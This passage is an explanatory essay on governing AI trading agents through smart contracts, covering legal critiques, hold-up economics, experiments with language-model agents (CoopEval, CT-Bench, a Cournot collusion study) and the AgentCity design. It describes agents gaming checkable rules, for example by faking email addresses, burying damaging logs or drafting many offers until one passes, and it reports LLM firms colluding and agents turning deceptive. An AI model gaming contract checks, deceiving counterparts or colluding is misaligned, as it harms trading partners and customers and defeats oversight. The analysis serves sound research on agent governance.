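The rule "do not deceive a trading partner" is hard to write as code for three reasons. Deceiving someone means, roughly, causing them on purpose to believe something false, and the blockchain has no record of what either agent believed or intended. People also disagree about which half-truths count as deception, and new tricks keep appearing. A programmer therefore has to replace the rule with one that a contract can check.

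Suppose an agent offers a furniture company's agent a list of 10,000 email addresses of office managers, and says that at least 90 per cent of them work. The price is 400 dollars, and the seller has staked 1,000. The programmer might start with a rule against false statements:

> An oracle sends test messages to 100 addresses picked at random. If fewer than 90 accept the message, the seller loses its stake.

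This rule wrongly permits a list of students' addresses, all of which work. It also punishes honest sellers. If exactly 90 per cent of the addresses work, the seller will still lose its stake about 42 per cent of the time through bad luck in the sampling. Lowering the pass mark to 85 cuts that risk to about 4 per cent, but then a seller whose list is only 85 per cent good will pass more than half the time. An agent looking for the cheapest way to pass could register a web domain for a few dollars, set it to accept mail for any name, and make up 10,000 addresses there. Every test would succeed, even though no office manager would ever read a message sent to those addresses.

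The programmer might try requiring disclosure instead:

> Before payment, the seller must give the buyer every record it holds about the list's quality. If a withheld record is discovered, the seller loses its stake.

If a rule requires a selling agent to disclose everything it knows, the agent can comply by burying the one damaging test result in 40,000 pages of logs. The rule also forbids it to keep its supplier's name secret, which honest traders do all the time. The easiest way around the rule is for the agent never to test the list it is selling, because it then has no test results to disclose. Or it could have a second agent run the tests and report only "sell" or "don't sell".

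A third approach ignores what the seller said and looks at whether the buyer is satisfied:

> If the buyer complains within seven days, the contract returns the price.

This rule permits any fraud that takes eight days to discover, and it penalises an honest seller when the office managers don't want the furniture. The seller with the made-up addresses could have a program answer the buyer's messages for a week, promising orders next month. The buyer can also exploit the rule by copying the list, making a false complaint, and keeping both the list and the 400 dollars.

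Combining the three rules would not help much, because the made-up addresses accept mail, the seller can delete the script that produced them, and the friendly replies keep the buyer from complaining until the eighth day. Anyone who knew all the facts would call it fraud, but none of the rules requires looking at all of them.

An agent needn't be malicious to end up here. If its principal tells it to earn as much as possible without losing its stake, it may treat the code as a full list of what is forbidden, much as the racing system treated points as the whole purpose of the race. The code is also public, so the agent can run it on its own computer before committing to anything. Suppose the rules catch 95 per cent of deceptive offers, and the agent drafts 50 whose chances of passing are independent. The probability that at least one would pass is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92 per cent, and the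 agent has to submit only that one. Holden and Malani count it as an advantage that parties can easily simulate what a smart contract will do, but this also helps a party that wants to get around the rules.

### What the legal critics object to

Much of the criticism from legal scholars concerns what parties lose when they have to state everything precisely. In Sklaroff's account, a vague term is cheap to write but may lead to expensive disputes later, while a precise term costs more to write and may turn out to be wrong. Precision can be worth the cost in a stable business, but parties in a fast-changing one may do better with a word like "reasonable" and a court that can judge with hindsight.

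His best example involves two blockchain companies. R3 agreed to help Ripple develop its business and to negotiate a longer partnership "in good faith". In return it got, among other things, an option to buy 5 billion units of XRP, Ripple's currency, at less than a cent each. The price then rose to about 20 cents, which made the option worth about a billion dollars. Ripple accused R3 of not doing its part, R3 insisted on the option, and they sued each other. A smart contract could have transferred the currency immediately. Sklaroff thinks Ripple would never have signed one without first defining everything R3 had to do, and nobody can write "good faith" as code. This is his explanation, not the companies', but the fact that two blockchain companies used an ordinary contract gives it some support.

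Levy (2017), in *Book-Smart, Not Street-Smart*, objects that smart contracts treat an agreement as a purely technical device, when people also use agreements to manage their relationships. People include terms that no court would enforce, such as a penalty for infidelity in a marriage contract, to tell each other what they expect. They leave terms vague because haggling over remote possibilities suggests distrust, and they often let a breach pass to keep a good customer. Levy draws on interviews Stewart Macaulay published in 1963, which showed that businessmen left much of their dealings loosely planned even when a lot of money was at stake.

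She also gives an example of enforcement becoming too easy. Some lenders have fitted cars with devices that disable the ignition as soon as the borrower misses a payment, much like the example Szabo gave in 1994. Poorer borrowers had relied on repossession taking time and trouble.

The objection that smart contracts prevent parties from overlooking breaches is weaker when only the injured party can call the penalty function, because that party can choose not to. If anyone can report a breach and collect a reward, the objection is stronger, since a stranger can trigger the penalty for a late delivery that the customer was happy to forgive.

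It is also unclear how much Levy's argument applies to AI agents. Two agents that meet once to trade $3 worth of data have no relationship to protect, and Levy thinks automation suits a stock trade better than a personal service. But the agents' principals may deal with each other for years. *Smart contracts and transaction costs* points out that a bad reputation may not follow a party that trades under a pseudonym. The informal enforcement Levy describes may therefore not be available when agents trade this way.

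A different objection is that contracts need a remedy when something has gone wrong. Werbach and Cornell (2017) argue in *Contracts Ex Machina* that contract law exists to provide one. Courts mostly hear complaints afterwards and award compensation rather than force people to perform, whereas smart contracts try to guarantee performance in advance and "admit no possibility of breach". That overstates what code can do, since an agent can easily breach a rule like the ban on reselling data. But the main argument still holds, because if one party signed under threat, or the code paid out in a case nobody had foreseen, somebody still has a grievance. Werbach and Cornell expect that person to go to court.

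Grimmelmann (2019), in *All smart contracts are ambiguous*, disputes the assumption that code has a definite meaning. In Python 2.7, 3/2 equals 1 because the language drops the fraction, but in Python 3.7 it equals 1.5. The result changed because the people who maintain Python changed what "/" means. Blockchains also depend on people agreeing about the rules. In 2017 Bitcoin's users disagreed about how large a block could be, and the chain split in two. A 32-megabyte block is now valid under one group's rules but not the other's.

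This shows that code can be ambiguous, but not that it is as ambiguous as prose, and Grimmelmann allows that smart contracts may turn out to be more predictable. Ethereum's users made a hard fork for The DAO, but they are unlikely to make one over $200. For most contracts, his remarks about oracles matter more. In a well-known American case, a buyer ordered "chicken" and expected young birds for broiling, while the seller thought any chicken would do. The judge consulted dictionaries, the parties' letters, trade custom, government standards and market prices, and found evidence on both sides. The buyer lost because it had to prove its reading and couldn't. If the parties had used a smart contract, the code would have specified exactly what to do once the oracle reported that chicken had arrived, but the oracle would have had to decide what "chicken" meant.

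### Possible repairs

The simplest response is to use code only for limits that a program can check by counting, and to leave everything else in prose. Sklaroff predicts that companies will do this, using smart contracts for parts of a deal within a broader written agreement. Klass, a contract scholar at Georgetown, notes that two businesses can sign a legal contract that governs their use of a smart contract. The cap of 50 queries an hour could stay in code, and the ban on reselling could go into a document that a court, or perhaps an AI judge, would interpret.

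This division can have a side effect, which the economists Bengt Holmstrom and Paul Milgrom described in 1991. If an agent has several tasks and is rewarded only for the one that is easy to measure, it may neglect the rest, as when a teacher whose pay depends on test scores teaches to the test. It is therefore sometimes better to weaken or drop the reward for the measurable task. A cap on queries seems harmless in this respect, because obeying it takes no effort away from other tasks. A penalty for every late delivery is riskier, because a seller could avoid the penalty by checking its data less carefully.

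The parties could instead let an AI model draft much more detailed rules. This would make drafting cheaper, and the rules might cover hurricanes, strikes and made-up email addresses before they caused any trouble. Sklaroff's 2017 argument about the cost of precision would lose some of its force. But more clauses would not establish what an agent believed or settle a disagreement about what counts as reasonable. The other side could also use AI to search the longer text for loopholes, and formal verification doesn't catch a loophole in the specification itself.

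Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield prefer to work on the agent, building AI systems that can predict what a community would condemn and weigh that disapproval when they act, as the human mover does with the vase. Language models are trained on a great deal of text about human norms, so prediction is probably the easier part by now. It is harder for a firm to rely on another firm's agent to weigh the community's disapproval, because it can't verify that the agent does so.

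Finally, the parties can agree to change the rule when it turns out badly. Someone then needs the authority to decide cases the contract doesn't cover. Sanford Grossman, Oliver Hart and John Moore showed, in what is now a standard result in economics, that this authority should go to the party whose decisions outside the contract matter most to the value of the deal. Among twenty firms that share a data service, that might be the firm that maintains the data, and the other nineteen would then have to worry about what it might demand.

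### The hold-up problem

Suppose an agent's principal spends 500 dollars adapting its software to one supplier's data format, and the supplier then threatens to stop deliveries unless the price doubles. The adaptation would be useless with any other supplier, so the principal may be better off paying the higher price. Economists call this hold-up. The greatest loss may come from investments that people never make because they expect such a demand.

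Courts find it hard to tell hold-up from an honest request for new terms. Holden and Malani discuss a case from the early 1900s in which a company hired fishermen in San Francisco for 50 dollars a season plus two cents a salmon. Once in Alaska, the men refused to work for less than 100 dollars plus the two cents. The trial court upheld the new wage, but the appeal court struck it down. Later historical research has found some evidence that the men were exploiting their position, and some that they had reason to think their nets were inadequate.

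Holden and Malani use invented figures for Apple and Corning, which makes glass for phones, to show what a smart contract could add. A piece of glass is worth 32 dollars to Apple and costs Corning 16 to make. Apple can raise its value to 40 by investing 5 dollars, and Corning can cut its cost to 10 by investing the same amount. If both invest, the total gain rises from 16 dollars to 40 − 10 − 5 − 5 = 20. But if they renegotiate the price afterwards and split the gains equally, Apple gets only 4 of the 8 dollars its investment created, and Corning gets 3 of its 6. Neither would recover its 5 dollars, so neither invests.

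Economists have known a solution since the 1990s. Apple makes one final offer, and Corning can accept it or insist on a default deal that the parties fixed at the start. The default pays Corning 23.33 dollars for a five-in-six chance of having to deliver. If Corning has invested, this leaves it with 23.33 − (5/6 × 10) − 5 = 10 dollars. If it hasn't, it gets 23.33 − (5/6 × 16), which is also 10, but a slightly different default would make investing the better choice. Apple's best offer just matches the default, at 25 dollars for certain delivery. Apple then keeps 40 − 25 − 5 = 10 dollars if it has invested and 32 − 25 = 7 if it hasn't, so both companies invest.

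The scheme fails if Apple can make a second offer. The parties could agree on a large penalty for making one, but courts dislike penalties that exceed the actual loss. The penalty would also have to go to an outsider to avoid distorting the incentives, and when it came due, both parties might prefer to cancel it and share the money. Holden and Malani propose a smart contract that sends the penalty to randomly generated addresses and then publishes their private keys, so that anyone can take the money. If a court orders Corning to compensate Apple, the contract can raise the penalty by the same amount.

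In theory this improves on paper contracts, but Holden and Malani report no trial of it, and they acknowledge that companies rarely use such schemes even on paper. They also disclose that both had consulted for a blockchain startup and that Malani advised another blockchain company, though they say this has no bearing on their argument.

The most serious weakness is that the parties can renegotiate outside the contract. Apple could follow the contract and then demand 5 dollars off the next order. Holden and Malani suggest giving the contract access to the parties' messages and bank accounts, but they concede that this would not detect in-person conversations. AI agents' messages would be easier to log than employees' messages, but the agents' principals could still talk by phone, and an agent could make the side deal from a new address.

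The scheme also requires both sides to know, and agree on, what each investment costs and achieves. Philippe Aghion and colleagues showed in 2012 that even a slight, honest disagreement can bring back bad outcomes, although a later experiment on related schemes found that small disagreements did less damage than large ones. Mistakes are another danger, because if Apple accidentally emails a draft, the contract will treat it as the final offer.

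Parties that don't have this much information can still use a smart contract to penalise any change to the original terms. Holden and Malani recommend this only if the parties expect hold-up to cost them more than inflexibility would. After the hurricane, such a contract would fine the widget maker and its customer for agreeing on a later delivery date.

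## Controlled experiments with agents under enforced rules

Agents may misread a good contract, refuse to sign it or be unable to write one. Researchers can test for these problems by having language-model agents play a game with known payoffs while a program enforces the rules. In the experiments described here, the researchers ran that program themselves, without a blockchain. The results therefore show how agents respond to reliable enforcement, not whether a smart contract would be reliable.

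Earlier work had tested simpler versions of the idea. In *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Andreas Haupt, Phillip Christoffersen and colleagues studied agents that learn by trial and error. The agents could agree on payments that depended on what each of them did, but the researchers fixed the form of the contract, and the agents settled only a number, such as the size of a payment. *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), by Giorgio Piatti and colleagues, introduced GovSim, a simulation in which language-model agents share a resource such as a fishery. The agents could discuss how much to catch, but nothing enforced their agreements. Most models used up the resource, and even the best sustained it in fewer than 54 per cent of runs. Those models are now old, and more recent experiments are a better guide.

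### Contracts that agents draft and vote on

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on four games in which selfish play leaves everyone worse off than cooperation. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, the older GPT-4o, a small Qwen model, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without step-by-step reasoning, counted as two models. The study instructed each model to maximise its own points and had the models play one another in every combination.

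- The prisoner's dilemma had the same payoffs as the data swap discussed earlier: 2 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 3 for a lone defector whose partner gets 0.
- In the public goods game, three players each decide whether to put 1 into a pot. The program multiplies the pot by 1.5 and splits it equally, so each player ends up with 1.5 if everyone contributes and 1 if nobody does.
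- In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest more money with another, who decides whether to share the returns.
- In the traveller's dilemma, two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5 dollars. If the prices match, both earn that price. Otherwise the cheaper seller earns the lower price plus 2, and the other earns the lower price minus 2. Each seller gains by slightly undercutting the other, until both charge 2.

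Without any further rules, the newer models defected almost every time. GPT-4o still cooperated about half the time in most of the games.

Tewolde and colleagues then added one of four mechanisms at a time. In the first, agents played repeatedly with the same partner, with an 80 per cent chance of another round after each one. In the second, agents changed partners every round and saw a record of each new partner's past play. The third was a mediator, a program that played for any agent that delegated to it, following a plan that everyone could read in advance. The fourth was a contract that moved points between players according to their actions. Each agent drafted a contract, the agents voted for every draft they approved of, and the draft with the most votes won. Each agent could then accept or reject it before playing.

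On the scale below, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates.

| Mechanism | Average payoff with all six models equally common | Average after selection for high scorers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, with changing partners | 0.23 to 0.32 | not calculated |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
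| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The last column comes from a simulation in which models that score well become more common and models that score badly die out. The models don't learn, so only their proportions change. After 1,000 steps, repeated play worked about as well as contracts. The lead contracts have in the middle column therefore matters mostly to a principal that can't choose whose agents it will meet.

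The ranking also depends on the game. In the public goods game, players averaged 1.44 points with contracts and 1.17 with repeated play. In the trust game, where full cooperation gives each player 10 points, they averaged 8.7 with contracts and 9.3 with repeated play.

With reputation, agents scored 0.32 when they saw a shorter record and 0.23 when they could also see how their partner's earlier partners had behaved. A public blockchain would give agents a very long record of this kind, and they may not use it well.

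Most models could draft a workable contract. In the public goods game, 94 per cent of the drafts made contributing at least as profitable as not contributing, whatever the other agents did. In the trust game, most models' drafts succeeded only 50 to 67 per cent of the time. One good draft was often enough, because the agents could vote for it.

A contract that produces cooperation may still be a bad deal for one of its signatories. Claude averaged 0.85 points in the public goods game with contracts, less than the 1 point it would have had if nobody had contributed. The Qwen model averaged 1.78, which is more than full cooperation gives. Since the group came close to full cooperation, the difference probably came from payments between the players. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts. The margin of error on Claude's score is 0.62, so one very bad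 contract in three runs could explain the low average, though even one may matter to a principal.

### Why bad outcomes remain possible

Tewolde and colleagues also prove a theorem about any game that has an equilibrium and another outcome that every player strictly prefers to it. Adding contracts or a mediator creates a new game in which some subgame perfect equilibrium gives everyone the payoffs of the preferred outcome. The same is true of repeated play, and of reputation with the longer record, if another round is likely enough. This theorem is narrower than the commitment folk theorem, which also covers lopsided outcomes, but it includes the steps of proposing a contract and voting on it.

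The proof for contracts uses a payment, *M*, that is larger than the difference between any two payoffs a player could get. Under the contract, every player that does its part collects *M* from each of the others. In the prisoner's dilemma, payoffs range from 0 to 3, so *M* can be 4. If both players cooperate, their payments cancel out, so only a lone defector ends up paying. This makes cooperating the dominant strategy, as it did in the data swap. Since both players can foresee this, each does best to accept the contract, vote for it and propose it.

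However, the theorem doesn't rule out the old result, in which both agents defect. Suppose one agent expects the other to reject every contract and defect. Accepting a contract would change nothing, because a contract takes effect only if everyone accepts it. Cooperating without a contract would give the agent a payoff of 0 instead of 1. It therefore can't do better than to reject and defect too, and the same reasoning applies to the other agent.

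Under the theorem, the mechanisms are equally capable of producing cooperation, so it can't explain why the models did so much better with contracts than with reputation. The size of the gap surprised Tewolde and colleagues. One reason for it may be that a good contract leaves an agent little to work out. Once the players had accepted one, choosing an action required simpler reasoning than any other step.

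Even that may be too hard for weak models. Tewolde and colleagues also ran a stag hunt, a game in which cooperating is already an equilibrium and players only have to trust each other to choose it. The Qwen model averaged 3.6 points out of 5 with no mechanism, 3.5 with contracts and 4.9 with repeated play.

The voting procedure also avoids a problem that real contracts would face. In the earlier example of three agents improving a shared tool, one agent could refuse to sign and hope that the other two would make a smaller deal without it. *CoopEval* holds one vote on one contract, and if any player rejects it, they all play the original game, so an agent gains nothing by holding out.

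### Code or plain language

The contracts in *CoopEval* are tables of payments, but people usually make agreements in words. Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026), in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, compared the two kinds of contract using the board game CT-Bench. Two players start in one corner of a four-by-four board and try to reach the opposite corner. To enter a square, a player must give up one chip of that square's colour. One player starts with 14 red chips and the other with 14 blue, and each also has 2 green chips for the goal square and any other use. Players score 20 points for reaching the goal plus 5 for every chip left over, or nothing if they fail to reach it.

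Wyse and colleagues use 80 boards. On 20, neither player needs help. On another 20, which they call mutually dependent, each player needs two chips from the other. On the remaining 40, the red player can finish alone but the blue player can't. Six models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, each played against a copy of itself, with instructions to be selfish.

In the main version, players promise to pay for each other's later moves instead of handing over chips in advance, and they can break the promise when the time comes. This is the hold-up problem again, because a player that has secured its own route no longer needs the other. Without a contract, the models broke 32 per cent of their promises on average, but Haiku broke only 1 per cent and the smaller Qwen model, Qwen-3-30B, broke 94 per cent.

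Wyse and colleagues let the players negotiate a contract before the first move. For a coded contract, another language model acted as judge and turned the conversation into a short list of squares and the player who would supply the chip for each. If both players approved the list, a program then carried it out automatically. A player scored zero if it had promised a chip it no longer had. For a natural-language contract, the judge instead reread the whole negotiation at each move and decided whether the agreement covered that move.

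Coded contracts raised the players' joint reward from 0.77 to 0.89 of the maximum. With natural-language contracts, it was 0.75. The effect of coded contracts varied by model. GPT-4.1 rose from 0.72 to 0.88, and the two Qwen models rose from 0.66 to 0.90 and from 0.52 to 0.82. Haiku gained only 0.02, and the two Llama models each lost 0.01.

A further test with mixed pairs suggests why. On the mutually dependent boards, GPT-4.1 and Qwen-3-30B averaged a combined score of about 31 points out of 140 without a contract, and Qwen kept only 6 of its 133 promises. A coded contract raised their combined average to about 107. Haiku kept all 81 of its promises to GPT-4.1, and that pair averaged 132 points without a contract and 120 with one. Automatic enforcement was very useful against a partner that broke its promises, but it seems to have hindered two agents that were already cooperating.

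When players could swap chips on the spot, neither had to rely on a promise, and coded contracts also helped less, raising the joint reward only from 0.81 to 0.84.

### Why the natural-language contracts did worse

On the mutually dependent boards, both players finished 79 per cent of the time with coded contracts, 61 per cent with no contract and, surprisingly, only 46 per cent with natural-language contracts, even though these were also enforced.

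Wyse and colleagues found that both kinds of contract covered about 1.3 squares per player. Each player needed two, so the players usually had to arrange the rest through ordinary promises. They proposed 3.0 further deals per game and accepted 1.4 with coded contracts, compared with 1.4 proposed and 0.7 accepted with natural-language contracts. When a model declined a further deal, it cited the existing contract as a reason 74 per cent of the time with coded contracts and 94 per cent with natural-language ones. Wyse and colleagues conclude that the natural-language contracts made the models too confident that they already had what they needed.

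This explanation fits the numbers but doesn't show which feature of the coded contracts helped. A missing square is probably easier to notice in a short list than in a long negotiation, so the clear record might matter more than the automatic payment. An experiment could test this by giving the players a written list and letting them decide whether to honour it.

Wyse and colleagues also checked 1,155 moves that the judge had approved under natural-language contracts and found only three errors. In each, the judge had confused one square with another nearby. This check couldn't detect moves the judge had wrongly refused, but there were probably few of them, since players used about as many covered squares as they did with coded contracts.

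### Who gained from the contracts

On the boards where only the blue player needed help, coded contracts raised its average reward by 68 per cent but did not significantly change the red player's. Only 6 per cent of these games left both players better off than they could have been alone, so a selfish red player generally had little reason to sign. Wyse and colleagues suggest that the red player failed to use its stronger position because it had to work out a good contract and a new route at the same time. In 49 per cent of the coded contracts on these boards, each player agreed to pay for the same number of squares.

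In another version, the contract divided the points for finishing instead of paying for squares, and the red player bargained harder. In one game between two copies of GPT-4.1, the red player opened by demanding all 20 of the blue player's finishing points and settled for 18, giving nothing in return. Across these games, red players that made a take-it-or-leave-it offer negotiated an average net gain of 7.4 points.

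Negotiation results also depended on what the players could see. The red player negotiated a net 12.9 points when GPT-4.1 could see the other player's position, chips and best route, but only 5.1 when neither player could see the other's situation. An agent that keeps its money on a public blockchain may face a similar problem, because the other side can see its balance before bargaining.

### Penalties for collusion

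Some of the cooperation in *CoopEval* would be price-fixing in a real market. In the traveller's dilemma, contracts raised the sellers' average earnings from 2.2 to 4.1 dollars, which counts as a success in the game. Tewolde and colleagues warn that their mechanisms could support collusion.

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested whether enforced rules could prevent collusion. The experiment used a Cournot market, a standard economic model in which firms choose how much to produce and their total output determines the price. Two firms, each run by a language model, could each make the same two products, and each could make one of them more cheaply than its rival.

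A simplified example shows why firms are tempted to divide the markets. Suppose each product sells for 100 dollars minus the number of units produced, and each firm spends 40 dollars per unit on the product that is cheaper for it to make and 50 on the other. If the firms compete in both markets, each product sells for 63.33 dollars and each firm earns about 722 dollars a round. If each firm makes only its cheaper product, it can sell 30 units at 70 dollars and earn 900, while customers pay more for fewer units. The firms can reach this arrangement without talking, because each can see what the other produced in earlier rounds.

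Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared three sets of rules. Under the first, the firms maximised profit. Under the second, their prompts also contained a written ban on colluding, including by dividing up the market. Under the third, the researchers published a graph of the states a firm could be in (in good standing, warned, fined or suspended) and the ways it could move between them. A program checked each round for signs of collusion, such as a firm specialising in one product. It could fine a firm 35, 75 or 100 per cent of its profits for the round, and firms that changed their behaviour could return to good standing.

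This is a system of sanctions, since the firms could still choose any quantities they liked unless the program had suspended them. The deterrence condition described earlier therefore applies. In the simplified example, dividing the market brings an extra 178 dollars a round, and a 35 per cent fine on profits of 900 dollars is 315 dollars. That fine deters a firm only if the chance of being fined each round is above about 56 per cent. If the fine were 75 per cent of profits, a chance of about 26 per cent would be enough.

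The researchers tested each set of rules in 90 runs, using three models alone and in mixed pairs. They scored collusion from 0 (none) to 4 (severe).

| Outcome | No governance | Written ban | Automatic penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71% | 69% | 24% |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50% | 44% | 6% |

Automatic penalties lowered the average collusion score by 1.28 standard deviations compared with no governance, a large effect, and by 1.21 compared with the written ban. All six combinations of models colluded less with penalties. The ban had mixed results. It lowered Grok-4 Fast's score from 3.20 to 2.40 but raised GPT-5 Mini's from 2.93 to 3.60.

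Publishing the penalties was not enough to stop the firms from breaking the rules. The program took action in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 427 fines, or nearly five per run, and 12 suspensions.

The result is less clear than the effect sizes suggest, because the program penalised much the same things that the researchers measured. It checked for specialisation and for markets dominated by one firm, which also determined the collusion score. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that firms might learn to game fixed thresholds. A firm that stayed just below them would look less collusive even if customers still paid too much. Average total profits fell from about 79,800 to 66,800 dollars, but fines reduce profits too, so the fall doesn't establish how much customers gained.

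Every round, the firms that faced penalties also got a notice of their current status and advice to "diversify across commodities", while the firms under the written ban got the same general text each time. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from this information rather than the penalties. A fourth group with notices but no fines would have helped to separate the two effects.

The researchers also chose the size of the fines and other settings by testing several versions in the same kind of market. They then stopped changing the rules and collected new runs for the comparison, which is good practice. However, the settings may not work as well in other kinds of markets.

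### An enforcer that sees everything

In all three experiments, the enforcing program had an exact record of what every agent had done, whereas a smart contract often has to rely on an oracle for that information.

In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting against a cooperator brings 1 extra point, so a contract that takes *M* from a lone defector but detects the defection only with probability *q* deters the agent only if *qM* is greater than 1. The payment of 1.5 used earlier works only if the contract detects more than two thirds of defections. With a payment of 4, as in the theorem's proof, detecting more than a quarter would be enough, but honest agents would lose more when the contract penalized them by mistake.

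The program could also always collect penalties because it kept the score. No agent could withdraw its money before a penalty arrived, open a new account or turn out to be bankrupt.

The agents also couldn't attack the rules. In *CoopEval*, an agent can choose an action from a list, but it can't deploy a side contract, bribe a voter or steal a key. The firms in the Cournot market had no way to pay each other for accepting a fine. In CT-Bench, an agent might in principle have written something in the negotiation to mislead the judge, a language model that read the whole conversation. But the experiment wasn't designed to test this, and the low error rate comes from agents that weren't told to try it. Ruan and Zhang have planned an experiment for AgentCity that would put the rules on a blockchain, which would make it possible to study at least some of these problems.

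### When enforcement costs money

The agents in these experiments didn't have to pay for enforcement either, unlike the people in a well-known experiment by Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992). Their paper, *Covenants with and without a Sword*, asked whether people who share a resource need an outside authority to make them keep their promises. An earlier version of the paper notes that fishers, irrigators and herders have often managed to monitor and punish one another without one.

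In the laboratory, groups of eight people repeatedly chose how much to invest in a shared resource. As in an overfished lake, investing too much reduced everyone's returns. Some groups could talk, some could pay a fee to fine another member, and some could do both. The table shows each group's gains from the resource as a percentage of the maximum possible, for the version in which members had the most to invest.

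| Arrangement | Gains from the resource | Gains after fees and fines |
|---|---|---|
| No discussion or fines | 21% | 21% |
| Fines only | 37% | 9% |
| One discussion | 55% | 55% |
| Repeated discussion | 73% | 73% |
| One discussion, and the group chose to have fines | 93% | 90% |

Fines alone improved how people used the resource, but they cost so much that the groups ended up worse off than without them. Groups that discussed the problem and chose to have fines did much better, partly because they rarely needed to fine anyone. These groups may also have been more cooperative to begin with, since other groups had the same choice and turned fines down.

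Talking helped people a great deal even when nothing enforced their agreements. The written ban in the Cournot market hardly helped the language models, but the comparison isn't quite fair, because the people made their own agreements, whereas the researchers imposed the ban. CT-Bench is a closer match, and it found that the value of an unenforced promise depended almost entirely on which model made it.

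The best human result also came from groups that had chosen their own penalties. Agents in *CoopEval* can choose their contracts too, but they pay nothing to enforce them. *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (Warnakulasuriya, Dissanayake and colleagues, 2025) made punishment costly. Eight language-model agents went out for meals in groups and split the bill, and each could order a cheap or an expensive meal. Punishing someone for ordering the expensive meal cost the punisher something and usually cost the offender more. Punishment encouraged cooperation, but the prompts had given each agent a strategy, such as always cooperating and punishing those who didn't, so it is still unclear whether agents without such instructions would pay to punish anyone.

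## Published designs for agent societies governed by contracts

In the experiments, the researchers supplied the enforcing program and decided who could change it. Agents with different owners would have to arrange both themselves. The most detailed published design for doing so is AgentCity, which Ruan and Zhang proposed in April 2026. In AgentCity, agents write the rules for each job, software carries them out, and humans judge disputes.

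Both authors belong to the NetX Foundation, which is building a blockchain for agents. A month earlier, Ruan (2026) set out a similar division of power in *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract*, as part of a much larger scheme with its own currency and more than sixty institutions modelled on the sociology of Talcott Parsons. In the foundation's white paper, the chapter *X. The Road Ahead* predicts a general intelligence made up of many agents and adds: "The only question is whether it will have a government. NetX is building it." The foundation therefore has a stake in whether agents need a blockchain.

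### Which rules the agents may change

AgentCity has three tiers of contracts. Humans write the first two, which agents can't alter. The foundational contracts state the economy's purpose and hard limits, register agents and their owners, and define what each official may do. The meta-contracts set the procedures for making rules, doing work and judging disputes. Agents control only the third tier, the operational contracts. Each job has its own operational contract, which divides the job into tasks and fixes each task's budget, deadline and required quality.

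Agents decide what work gets done but not how the system evaluates them. Humans set the minimum stakes, the voting quorum and how fast reputations change. Ruan and Zhang do not let agents control reputation because, in an earlier simulation of an agent economy, 31.4 per cent of agents became deceptive when nothing protected the reputation system.

Ruan and Zhang call smart contracts the law that agents produce, but the agents don't write any code. An official called the Codifier fills in a template, and agents can't add new templates. This makes badly written contracts less likely, but it also prevents the group from adopting kinds of rules that the template writers didn't foresee.

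The Codifier is one of four "clerks", AI agents that come with the system. The Registrar admits agents and records who owns them, the Speaker runs debates, and the Regulator supplies evidence and inspects the process. All other agents are "producers", which vote and compete for work.

### One rule from proposal to payment

Ruan and Zhang's sample job is to read a list of web pages, sort them by topic and write a report. An agent might propose that three agents classify every page and that a result count only if two of them agree. The proposal needs five sponsors. The Regulator then publishes performance records, such as how often a single classifier has been wrong. The agents hold a straw poll and debate for up to three rounds, speaking in random order.

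At least 60 per cent of the agents must take part in the vote. Each has one vote, whatever its stake or reputation, and ranks all the options. AgentCity counts the rankings by Copeland's method, which compares the options two at a time and picks the one with the most wins. Suppose twenty agents are choosing between one, three and five classifiers per page:

- Nine prefer one, then three, then five.
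- Seven prefer five, then three, then one.
- Four prefer three, then five, then one.

Copeland's method picks the option of using three classifiers, which beats using one by 11 votes to 9 and using five by 13 to 7. If only first choices counted, using one classifier would win with nine votes.

An owner with several agents gets several votes. In the prototype, registering an agent takes a refundable deposit of about $2.50, so fifty extra votes would tie up only about $125. For jobs worth $100,000, Ruan and Zhang recommend a deposit of $10,000 per agent. They also look for groups of agents whose rankings are suspiciously similar.

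Next, a program checks the winning proposal against the foundational contracts. The budget must be within limits, agents with the necessary abilities must exist, the plan must respect the separation of powers, and the dependencies between tasks must be consistent. Ruan and Zhang say this makes unconstitutional legislation "impossible, not merely punishable", but that is true only of the four conditions the program checks. A plan to copy the web pages in breach of copyright would pass if it met them.

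The Codifier then fills in the template. Another program compares every value in the finished contract with the approved proposal and rejects the contract if any value differs.

Agents now bid for the work. By default, quality counts for 60 per cent of a bid's score and price for 40 per cent:

score = 0.6 × reputation × match + 0.4 × (1 − price/budget)

"Match" measures how well the agent's abilities fit the task. If an established agent has a reputation of 0.8 and a match of 0.9, and asks for 900 dollars out of a 1,000-dollar budget, it scores 0.472. A newcomer starts with a reputation of 0.5, so with the same abilities it would have to ask for less than 495 dollars to win.

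Before work begins, the contract checks the agent's identity and confirms that its software matches the registered version. The agent works off-chain, then records a fingerprint of its activity log on the blockchain so it can't rewrite the log later. Meanwhile, a monitor called the Guardian compares the agent's behaviour with its usual pattern. It freezes the task if the difference is too large or the agent uses tools more than 40 times.

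The two-out-of-three rule applies at the verification stage. In one worked example, the contract accepts three outputs because their hashes are 88 to 93 per cent similar. This can't work as written, because changing one character of a text produces a completely different hash. Comparing hashes can show that two agents chose the same label, such as "sport". To judge whether two longer texts are similar, the contract would need the texts, or an oracle that had compared them.

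If the result passes a final check of the output, the contract pays the agent and updates its reputation.

### The human judges

If the Guardian freezes a task or someone contests a result, the matter goes to the Override Panel, a group of at least five people. The panel can freeze or release work, order penalties and amend the foundational contracts. Any penalty falls on the agent's owner, and panel members can't judge cases involving their own agents.

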